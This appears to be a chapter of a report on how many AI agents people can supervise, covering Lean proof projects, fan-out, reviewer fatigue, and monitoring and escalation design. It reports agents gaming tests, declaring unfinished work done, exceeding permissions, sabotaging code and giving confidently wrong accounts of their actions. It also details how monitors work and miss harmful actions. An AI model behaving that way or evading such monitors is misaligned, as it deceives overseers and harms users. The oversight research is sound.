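The company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

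Axiom gave the agents a starting blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the work had 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks. Twentieth-century mathematicians had in effect already divided the job by proving the classification in more than 500 separate articles.

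The published articles also contained mistakes. Most were minor, but Axiom had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record. In the most serious case, a 1986 argument relied on a false claim. Axiom worked with two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to prove a new theorem that closed the gap. FormaTheoria also stops at doubtful passages and passes them to a person. Translating thousands of known steps suits a large team, but fixing a gap in the argument can still require a few specialists.

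### Why checkable results suit large teams

Lean checks every proof the same way, whichever agent wrote it. A bad proof wastes tokens, but Lean rejects it before other agents can treat it as finished. So the agents don't have to trust one another, and a person doesn't have to read everything they wrote. At five seconds a line, reading the 13 million lines of the first Fermat proof would take about nine working years. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that a person needs to review only a few dozen lines per publication, which contain the definitions and the final statements.

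Those few lines matter because Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Anthropic therefore compared its final statement with the one in Lean's standard library. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bug in Lean itself that made a very short, bogus proof of the theorem appear correct in version 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the bug in the next version. Anthropic had also run two independent external checkers on its proof.

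Both large projects followed proofs that people had already found. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, although it shows what computer checking can now do. A team looking for an unknown proof has no published proof to divide among its members, so the success of 1,000 agents here is weak evidence that 1,000 would help discover one.

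Software has a less complete check, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler* describes how an engineer at Anthropic had parallel agents build a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer. It explains that tests have to be nearly perfect, because agents pursue whatever passes them.

The project also shows that a good check can make work easier to divide. Compiling the core of the Linux operating system was a single task, so a failure did not show which part was at fault. A better check compiled a random selection of files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established one. The agents could then trace failures to particular files and repair different bugs at the same time.

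Much other work has no comparable test. A program can check that the Lisbon trip costs less than 1,200 euros, but not that the traveller will like the hotel. Another agent can review the choice, though copies of one model may make the same mistake. If a person reviews it, that work cannot be divided among agents. Suppose one agent would take 100 hours to do a job and a person would need five hours to check the result. Adding agents could then make the whole process at most about 20 times faster, even if the agents did all their work in parallel.

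### Accounts from people who run many agents

The available reports from people who use large numbers of agents are anecdotes, mostly from people who build or sell agent software, and they differ on how to organise the work. In *He runs 100s of AI agents … here's how*, Koetsier (2026) interviewed Steve Ancheta, whose company Zig.ai sells software for sales teams. Ancheta said that what a user sees as one agent can be hundreds of specialised agents that write messages, follow up with customers and update records.

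David Cramer, a co-founder of the software company Sentry, prefers a single agent with access to everything it needs. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports that Cramer's agent, Junior, does nearly every job at Sentry and contributes more changes to the company's code than anyone else. A team of five spent thousands of hours building Junior, and Cramer advises most companies not to attempt the same. He thinks human attention is now the limiting factor.

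At the same event, Clement Pang described Intent, an open-source system that coordinates many agents through a graph of tasks. He said that agents often stop early, treating unfinished work as done, so Intent notifies them when a completed task makes new ones possible. Intent now makes specialised roles optional and lets the model decide when to delegate. Pang still finds parallel work worthwhile for small, clear tasks, such as adapting an app for other languages.

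Cramer and Pang agree that agents waste a lot of effort waiting. Cramer mentioned a report that the company Intercom had spent about 60% of its tokens on agents that kept checking whether proposed code changes were ready. Cramer and Pang now wake an agent only when something happens, such as a failed test or a new comment, so their agents are active for a smaller share of the time.

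## How many running agents one person can supervise

Developers who run several coding agents at once usually keep about three going, and a few manage 10 to 15. Those numbers will rise as agents need help less often. But in an Anthropic test, people who approved an agent's commands one by one missed most of the dangerous commands, so a person can run more agents than they are really supervising.

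### Neglect time and interaction time

In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University studied how many robots one person could operate. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out. It depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, gave the relationship as:

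fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works for 15 minutes on its own and then needs five minutes of attention. During those 15 minutes the operator can attend to three other robots, so the fan-out is four. With a fifth robot, one of them would always be waiting.

Crandall and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others, so one robot that needs frequent attention can limit the whole team. If an agent needs an answer every ten minutes, its owner has at most ten minutes for the others before returning to it.

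Neglect time also depends on the owner's standards and on the task. An owner who insists on better work has to check more often, and a robot in a cluttered room gets stuck sooner than one in an empty room. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, but the robot then gets less done. They also imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that its operator has less free time than before. The same can happen to someone who spends a morning writing instructions for an agent that then works for an hour.

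### What operators managed in experiments

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how many robots one person could keep moving. In each test, eight people searched mazes for ten targets, each using 18 simulated robots, which was more than they could keep busy. The fastest won prize money; some earlier volunteers, who were paid regardless of performance, had hardly tried. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, others bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a path around nearby obstacles. The table shows the average number of robots moving at once.

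| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a path | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Better robots raised fan-out the most, though even in the best case half of the 18 stood idle. A worse display lowered fan-out with every type of robot. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so the operator could not keep even one robot moving all the time. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, just as a faster AI model will reach its next question sooner.

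Giving the command was a small part of the interaction. The operator first had to notice which robot needed help, remember what it had been doing, and work out a solution. Noticing and remembering take longer with more robots, so interaction time rises with fan-out, and the simple formula overestimates how many robots one operator can supervise.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first let robots run alone until they got stuck, but this gave much longer times than real use, because operators saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or set short, easy goals when they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the operator's judgement affects how close they get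 to it. An owner who trusts agents too little will run fewer than they could, while one who trusts them too much will run more than they can supervise and come back after the agents have already gone wrong.

Waiting lowers the number further. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied a highly automated system in which the operator dealt only with exceptions. Vehicles still had to wait while operators worked out what was going on. These delays alone cut the number of vehicles an operator could handle by 36%, compared with a model that left out waiting. Nadella's inbox of exceptions would have the same weakness, because the person using it would know little about an agent until it asked for something.

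### The review load of a thousand agents

If 1,000 agents run continuously and each needs a three-minute decision every eight hours, together they need 125 decisions an hour. Those decisions take 375 minutes, which is more than six people's work around the clock. Over 24 hours, the total is 150 hours of review, or about 19 eight-hour shifts.

In this example, fan-out is 480 / 3 + 1, or 161 agents per person. If the reviewer also needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, fan-out drops to 97, and supervising the 1,000 agents takes more than ten people at a time.

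Even these figures assume that requests arrive one after another with no gaps. If they arrive at random and each takes three minutes, queueing theory gives the average delay before the reviewer gets to one:

average wait = 3 minutes × busy share / (2 × (1 − busy share))

Requests wait 1.5 minutes on average when the busy share, the fraction of time the reviewer spends on decisions, is 50%. The wait rises to six minutes at 80%, 13.5 minutes at 90% and nearly half an hour at 95%. Reviewers therefore need some free time to keep waits short, and a limit of 80% leaves room for about 128 agents. A half-hour wait may not matter when an agent is tidying files, but the Lisbon traveller could lose her hotel room while her agent waits for approval.

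The same arithmetic applies to the executives' forecasts. If Huang's 100 agents per employee ran around the clock and each needed three minutes of attention every eight hours, the employee would have 15 hours of review a day. For one person to supervise 1,000 agents at three minutes per decision, each agent would have to run for about 50 hours between decisions. For a million agents, the interval would be 5.7 years.

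Agents that are mostly idle need much less supervision. If each of the 1,000 agents runs a 45-second check every half hour, an average of 25 are running at any time. If each needs one three-minute decision for every eight hours of running time, together they need about nine minutes of review an hour, which one person could do alongside other work. The supervision required therefore depends on how many agents are running and how often they need a person.

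### Longer runs and larger mistakes

Letting agents work longer between reviews raises fan-out less than the formula implies, because a longer run leaves more to review. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to recall what the agent was doing, plus 15 seconds for each hour it has worked. For the last column of the table, suppose also that the agent makes one mistake at a random point in its run and then builds on it.

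| Unattended run | Length of review | Fan-out | Average work built on the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.25 minutes | 49 | 30 minutes |
| 8 hours | 3 minutes | 161 | 4 hours |
| 24 hours | 7 minutes | 207 | 12 hours |
| 1 week | 43 minutes | 235 | 3.5 days |

Lengthening each run from an hour to a day quadruples fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise. Lengthening it from a day to a week raises fan-out by only 14% but puts seven times as much work at risk. Fan-out stays below 241 however long the run, because the reviewer needs 15 seconds for each hour of work.

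*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. At 40 tokens a second, an agent writes 144,000 tokens in an hour, of which a person can read about 80 in 15 seconds. Reading everything would take more than seven people per agent. A review that short must therefore rely on summaries and test results, which may not show a mistake.

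Developers often choose shorter runs for this reason. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that developers split work into small pieces so that they could test each one and limit how much code an error affected. One developer had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents did things nobody had asked for. An agent may also change other parts of the code while fixing a problem, and several developers said they had to check everything again after each fix.

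### How many agents developers run

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at one company, all of whom regularly ran several coding agents. Eight said they typically ran three at once. Individual maximums ranged from three to eight, though one person also described handing small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud. They started running extra agents to fill the time they spent waiting for the first. One who ran five or six said that redirecting the agents and answering their questions had become full-time work again.

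These numbers are small, but they fit the formula. Claude Code's median stretch of work lasts 45 seconds. If the user takes 20 seconds to read the result and reply, fan-out is about three. Its longest stretches last about 45 minutes, which gives a fan-out of ten if each review takes five minutes. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described running five agents in his terminal and another five to ten in a browser. To keep 15 agents busy with five-minute reviews, each agent must run for 70 minutes between reviews.

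A better display can help one person supervise more agents. Long and colleagues built one that plans which tasks can run in parallel, records each agent's work and flags the agents that need an answer. They gave 16 developers 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks, once with this tool and once without. With it, developers ran an average of 3.3 agents at once at their peak, compared with 2.3 without it, and finished 63% more tasks per minute. They also thought they could comfortably supervise four agents in future with the tool, compared with 2.6 without it.

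The gain in supervision is less clear. Developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The experiment also left out reviewing and merging code, which would take up much of the time in a real project. It shows that a better display lets people keep more agents busy, but not that it lets them check more work.

### What developers check and what they skip

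Dhanorkar and colleagues looked more closely at the checking by interviewing 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's run. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They rarely watched an agent at work. If one went wrong, some found it easier to stop it and start again with a better prompt than to correct it midway. They did most of their checking at the end, and how thoroughly they checked depended on what was at stake. A developer whose code had to fit into a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line," while another let agents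 "run wild" on prototypes.

For the final review, developers relied on shortcuts:

- They read the plan instead of the work and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

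Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are sound. A good set of tests can find errors that a tired reader would miss. The last shortcut is more worrying because it removes human checking where the person is least able to spot a mistake. Interviews cannot show how many errors got through. These developers also mostly gave agents small tasks, and people who leave agents running for hours probably skip more checks.

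### Approval by habit

Many agent programs ask the user's permission before potentially risky actions, but this doesn't guarantee close supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. But when Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected 39% of them. People seem to think harder about a single decision on the direction of the work than about repeated requests to run commands.

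Anthropic tested whether people supervising an AI agent would refuse a dangerous request, using 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

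The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automatic check. But low stakes don't easily explain the drop during a session, since the stakes were the same throughout. Long and colleagues describe another experiment with a similar result. Of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, 94% didn't notice when an agent sabotaged their code. When a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't thought much about the warning.

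Many users stop approving individual actions. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. This suggests that at least some of them were watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

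Supervising in that way leaves more time for other agents. It may also reduce quality only slightly, at least for skilled users. Within Anthropic, people stepped in 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent can also ask for help. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A person can safely look away for longer if the agent recognises when it needs help.

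### Why supervision may weaken with practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. Agents produce more than people can follow and ask for many approvals, so people fall back on quick, habitual judgements. This leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Supervisors also lose situation awareness, because people who only watch a process understand its current state less well than people who take part in it. Over time, supervisors lose skills they no longer use, and beginners may never acquire them.

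Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. A machine that handles all the ordinary cases leaves the operator only the rare and difficult ones, with less practice to draw on. Mitchell and colleagues see a further danger with agents, because companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their models. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents that sound confident, and later reviewers will find mistakes even harder to see.

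Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about tired reviewers, since their performance fell within a single session. A break might have restored it, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting damage. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation, people's own reports and early findings on brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is quite different from supervising an agent. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, which suggests that experience with agents doesn't only make people passive. But people who keep using such a tool for 750 sessions may have been better at supervising it from the start.

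Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but people often don't read explanations closely, and a convincing explanation can make them trust a wrong answer. The third is that better training will make agents so reliable that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this training often relies on human ratings, and people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers.

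The answer to the third objection is the least complete. Agents in mathematics learn from automatic proof checks as well as from people's opinions, and they can become reliable without any human rating. But this works only for tasks that have a dependable test.

### Oversight saturation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review them. Reviewers first trust the output too much, then approve by reflex, and may eventually stop paying attention. Over time, they can lose the knowledge they need to review well.

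Saturation is hard to notice when a person reviews agents' requests. In the robot experiments, an overloaded operator left robots visibly standing still, but an overloaded reviewer can clear the queue by spending ten seconds on each request instead of three minutes. The agents keep working and every action has a recorded human approval, so the system appears to be working well until a serious mistake gets through.

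Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. An organisation would track how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they overrule an agent, and would insert known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. If the load exceeded the limit, the organisation would add reviewers, slow the agents down or pause the less important ones. Reviewers would also need the authority to stop an agent and undo its actions, because someone who can only approve requests has little control.

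Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar tests, along with breaks, rotation between jobs and regular practice without AI. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's, so that it does not sway them. They admit that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance.

All of these measures take time, so they lower fan-out. Suppose a person can do four hours of careful review a day and each decision takes three minutes. That allows 80 decisions a day. An agent that runs around the clock and needs a decision every eight hours needs three a day, so the person can supervise about 26 such agents. The formula gave 161 for the same agents because it doesn't account for the reviewer's fatigue or time off. Even 80 decisions may be too many, because Anthropic's testers did badly after 50,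 although their requests were shorter and more repetitive.

### Whether managers already do this

One view is that the owner of a thousand agents doesn't need to review everything they do, just as a chief executive runs a company without seeing most of what its employees do. The owner can set goals and limits, look at results and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic similarly argues that a supervisor needs to be able to intervene when it matters but does not have to approve every action.

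The comparison with managers holds for much of the work done before an agent starts. A developer can write one set of instructions for a thousand agents, just as a manager writes one policy for a whole department. Dhanorkar and colleagues already see programmers turning into "developer-managers", who spend more time on design and review than on writing code. The comparison also holds where results are easy to measure, as when a manager judges a sales team by its sales or a computer checks a proof.

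The comparison with a chief executive fails because a large company has many people supervising. If every manager in a company of 200,000 directly supervises ten people, the company has about 20,000 managers, and the chief executive directly supervises only ten people. A person with 200,000 agents would have none of those managers to notice and correct problems.

Delegating to agents is also riskier than delegating to employees. An employee can lose a bonus, a job or a professional licence, but Reid and colleagues note that nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does. They consider treating a new agent like an apprentice and giving it more responsibility as it proves itself, but conclude that it still would not be accountable in the way an employee is. The person who delegated the work may also be legally responsible for it.

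A manager who doubts a decision can ask for the reasons, but an agent's answer is less dependable than an employee's. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's explanation of its actions was wrong about 10% of the time, and that the agent sounded just as confident when it was wrong. In a team of agents, the reasoning may also be spread over many contexts, with no single record of how the team reached a decision.

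Employees with different training and experience often catch one another's errors, but a thousand agents that run the same model may all make the same error. A person who finds it in one agent can correct the instructions for all of them at once. If nobody checks a case where the error appears, however, the agents can repeat it a thousand times in an hour.

Loss of skill is a weaker difference between supervising agents and managing people, since people who manage other people have the same problem. Many supervise specialists whose work they could not do, or have not done for years. They rely on others in the organisation who still can. If agents do all the junior work, a company may eventually have nobody left with those skills.

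If each supervisor oversees ten agents or ten lower-level supervisors, a thousand agents need 111 supervisors. Developers have started to give some of these supervisory jobs to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a developer who had one agent review another's code and send it back until it was clean. Another developer built a relay that passes messages between two agents, and stops them and alerts him if anything strange happens.

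## Automatic monitoring and supervision by exception

Software can check every action that a thousand agents take for less than 1% of what the agents cost. But the results are hard to use, because harmful actions are so rare that even a very accurate monitor raises far more false alarms than true ones. In supervision by exception, a person sees only the cases that an agent or a monitor escalates, or passes to them for a decision. How well this works depends on which cases are escalated and on what limits the agents the rest of the time.

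### How a monitoring chain works

Monitoring starts with a record of each agent's instructions, tool calls, results and permissions, and of who approved what. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that the record should also show which earlier results and messages each action depended on. A bad outcome can come from several decisions that were each reasonable on their own, and a chronological list of actions won't show how they combined.

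Fixed rules are the check that needs the least computing. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a rule can detect when an agent writes outside an allowed folder, attempts a forbidden operation or lacks a required approval. But no simple rule can determine whether the Lisbon traveller wants the hotel room her agent is about to book, so the chain needs a second model for questions like that.

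Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that combines fixed rules with a second model. The rules let the agent read files, search code and edit files inside its own project, where the user can review and undo the edits. The second model checks other actions, such as running system commands, contacting websites and starting subagents. It first decides in a single token whether to block the action, and it leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action with step-by-step reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to allow something it shouldn't.

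The second model has more than 20 default rules for what to block, including irreversible deletions, sending private data outside and turning off logs. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full control of the account, and the check caught the mismatch.

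Subagents need extra checks because they receive their instructions from an orchestrator, which makes every task appear to have been authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore checks each assignment before the orchestrator sends it, and reviews everything the subagent did before it returns its results.

The last step is an audit, in which people examine a sample of the actions that the monitor allowed. Without one, an organisation learns about false alarms from annoyed users but may never learn about the actions that the monitor wrongly allowed.

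### What monitoring costs

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calculates a monitor's cost by multiplying the tokens it reads and writes by their prices. A monitor that reasons before it answers writes 10 to 100 times as many tokens.

Monitoring costs can be compared with the cost of the agent-hour in the earlier example, which took 100 steps and cost $4.76 on Fable 5.2 or $1.02 on Haiku 4.5. *StepShield* (2026) puts the cost of a check by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, at $0.0003 a step. In its tests, fixed rules settled 74.2% of steps for free, so about a quarter went to the model. The first two rows of the table use these figures. The other two assume that Haiku rereads the agent's whole context at every step, using a cache, and writes either a five-token verdict or 500 tokens of reasoning.

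| How each step is checked | Cost per agent-hour | Share of a Fable agent's cost | Share of a Haiku agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first, then a small model for unclear steps | $0.008 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Small model for every step | $0.03 | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Haiku reads the whole context | $0.49 | 10% | 48% |
| Haiku reads the whole context and reasons | $0.74 | 16% | 73% |

Monitoring is cheap relative to the agent when the monitor reads little or the agent runs on an expensive model. A careful monitor for a cheap agent can cost nearly as much as the agent. The cost depends much more on the ordinary work than on the number of bad actions. In *StepShield*, raising the share of rogue runs from 1% to 20% raised the share of steps that needed the model only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

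A company that runs the model itself can instead use small classifiers that read signals inside the model, which avoids paying for a second model to read the text. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 of these classifiers at once, and the system kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. On 24 tasks with a small Google model, the classifiers were right about 80% of the time, which is too inaccurate to rely on alone but useful as a first check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which such a first check passed suspicious cases to a language model. The combination achieved most of the language model's accuracy at little more than the cost of the first check. People who rent a closed model cannot add these classifiers themselves.

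### Why false alarms outnumber true ones

Suppose that 1,000 agents take 1,000 actions each in a day, and that ten of the million actions are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At three minutes per alarm, reviewing them takes 500 hours a day, or 63 eight-hour shifts. Catching every harmful action would add only 0.1 true alarms a day, so improving the ratio requires reducing false alarms. For true and false alarms to be equally common, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only one harmless action in 100,000.

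Test results can hide this problem. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in real life but common in a benchmark designed to study it. If half of the actions in a test were harmful, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

A second check greatly reduces false alarms but misses more harmful actions. Anthropic tested its two stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong flags to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The second stage therefore cleared 95% of the false alarms, but also 11% of the correct ones. The 17% figure is rough because it represents only nine of the 52 cases.

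Risk tiers reduce the number of actions that need a check. The table applies Anthropic's proportions to the million actions, then adds a rule that exempts the 80% with the lowest risk. One of the ten harmful actions is assumed to be among those exempted.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 500 hours |
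| Two checks | 8.8 | 1.2 | 470 | 24 hours |
| Risk tiers and two checks | 7.9 | 2.1 | 94 | 5 hours |

The work falls from 63 shifts to less than one, but with two more missed actions a day. That may still be safer in practice, since tired reviewers would miss many of the ten real alarms among 10,000 false ones.

Judging whole runs instead of single actions can also reduce the number of false alarms. If the agents complete 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of runs raises only 100 false alarms. But a reviewer then has to look through 100 actions for each alarm, and the alarm may come too late to prevent harm. Pramod and colleagues give the example of data theft, which can't be undone.

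Random sampling is a poor way to find rare harm. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of each day's unescalated actions at random, which takes 50 hours. The chance that a day's sample includes one of the two missed actions is about 0.2%, so on average they would find the first after 16 months. Reviewers would do better to sample the flags that the second check cleared. The arrangement with risk tiers produces about 1,900 of these a day, of which one is probably a real case. Checking 100 of them takes five hours and has a 5% chance of finding it.

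Random sampling is better at finding common faults. If 1% of actions have the same fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Random sampling is also the only one of these checks that covers the exempted actions.

Some harm comes from many actions together, each acceptable on its own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research leader whose agent manages her appointments. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, because the slot is taken or the request came late. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. A monitor could approve every refusal, and a reviewer could agree every time. The fault appears only when someone counts the refusals by type of visitor, and only someone who cares about supervising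 students would think to do that.

### Which cases reach the person

Foster argues that when agents run continuously, a supervisor's main task changes from giving commands to allocating attention. The first way to save attention is to block suspicious actions without telling anyone. At Anthropic's final rate of 0.4%, a million actions a day would produce about 4,000 wrong blocks, but after most of them the agent would only have to try again. If wrong blocks occurred at random, three in a row would happen about once every two weeks across all 1,000 agents. They probably happen more often, because an agent that retries a blocked action in a slightly different form is likely to be blocked again. But the owner also doesn't hear about most of the correct blocks unless she reads the log.

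For the remaining cases, whether to ask a person depends on how much worse a mistake is than an interruption. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns a penalty of 50 to letting through an action that should never run and a penalty of 1 to asking a person unnecessarily, so an action is worth escalating if there is more than a 2% chance that it should never run. In the example, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.1% with a single check, 1.8% with two checks and almost 8% with risk tiers, so only the risk tiers produce alarms that clearly deserve a person's time. An owner whose agents can move her pension savings would set a much higher penalty for missing a dangerous action, which would lower the threshold.

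Turan also simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the system escalated all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of the actions. With other limits on the reviewer's capacity, the best share to escalate was between 64% and 72%. These percentages don't apply to ordinary work, because Turan chose mostly hard cases and assumed the rate at which the reviewer tired. But the simulation shows how asking a person more often can make a system less safe. The paid testers approved more dangerous commands late in a session, which suggests that Turan's assumption about tiring is reasonable.

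Some experimental evidence supports selective review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment in which people who reviewed only selected cases caught about 15% more of the real problems than people who reviewed everything, with the same rate of false alarms.

People also disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 87 of them safe in its pragmatic role and only 45 in its cautious role. Human reviewers might differ more or less than that, but a general-purpose threshold will still be wrong for many owners, so they need to be able to set their own.

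An escalation also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that agents send their questions to an orchestrator, which decides whether a person needs to see them. The orchestrator can also start a review itself if it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that each flag needs someone responsible for it and must record what it has paused.

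Large agent platforms already work in a similar way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that they have independently adopted the same basic method, in which an agent pauses before an important action and continues only after a recorded decision. Amazon's service lets a person either approve an action or take control and change its details. If the Lisbon traveller's agent finds a room that it cannot cancel, she can take control and correct the dates instead of just refusing. Her rules should also cover what happens if the offer expires while she is asleep.

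### Standing limits and stop controls

Baum and colleagues call the standing rules that an owner gives her agents a "normative agenda". In it, she states what the agents are for, what they may and may not do, which values should guide them when no rule fits, and when they must ask. She then inspects what they did and revises the rules. The table shows some limits the Lisbon traveller could set.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
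|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Agents may search and book but not change passwords | A bad choice among permitted hotels |
| Spending limit | 400 euros per booking and 1,200 in total | Unwanted purchases below the limit |
| Reversible by default | Only rooms with free cancellation | Nobody notices before the deadline |
| Time limit | Access to the card ends with the trip | Mistakes during the trip |
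| Stop control | One command halts every agent | Anything the agents have already done |

A monitor reduces the number of harmful actions, while a limit reduces the damage that each one can do. If no action can cost more than 50 euros, the two harmful actions that the monitor misses each day can cost at most 100 euros together. But a thousand agents that may each spend 50 euros a day can together spend 50,000 euros a day, so the owner also needs a limit on their combined spending.

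Foster suggests budgets for time, tokens and risk as well as money, and wants the system to predict how much of its budget an agent will use and step in before it runs out. When an agent delegates work, it should pass on only part of its own budget and permissions, and the owner should be able to withdraw them later. Most importantly, a small program outside the agent should enforce the limits. A payment service can refuse anything above 400 euros whatever the model outputs, and testing that service is far easier than predicting everything a model might do.

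Manual stop controls are less useful when there are many agents. The thousand agents in the example take about 700 actions a minute, so they will take about 7,000 more if the owner needs ten minutes to notice a problem and press the button. Some stops therefore have to be automatic, for example when spending suddenly rises. A stop must also reach every subagent and withdraw its access to accounts, or part of the work will continue.

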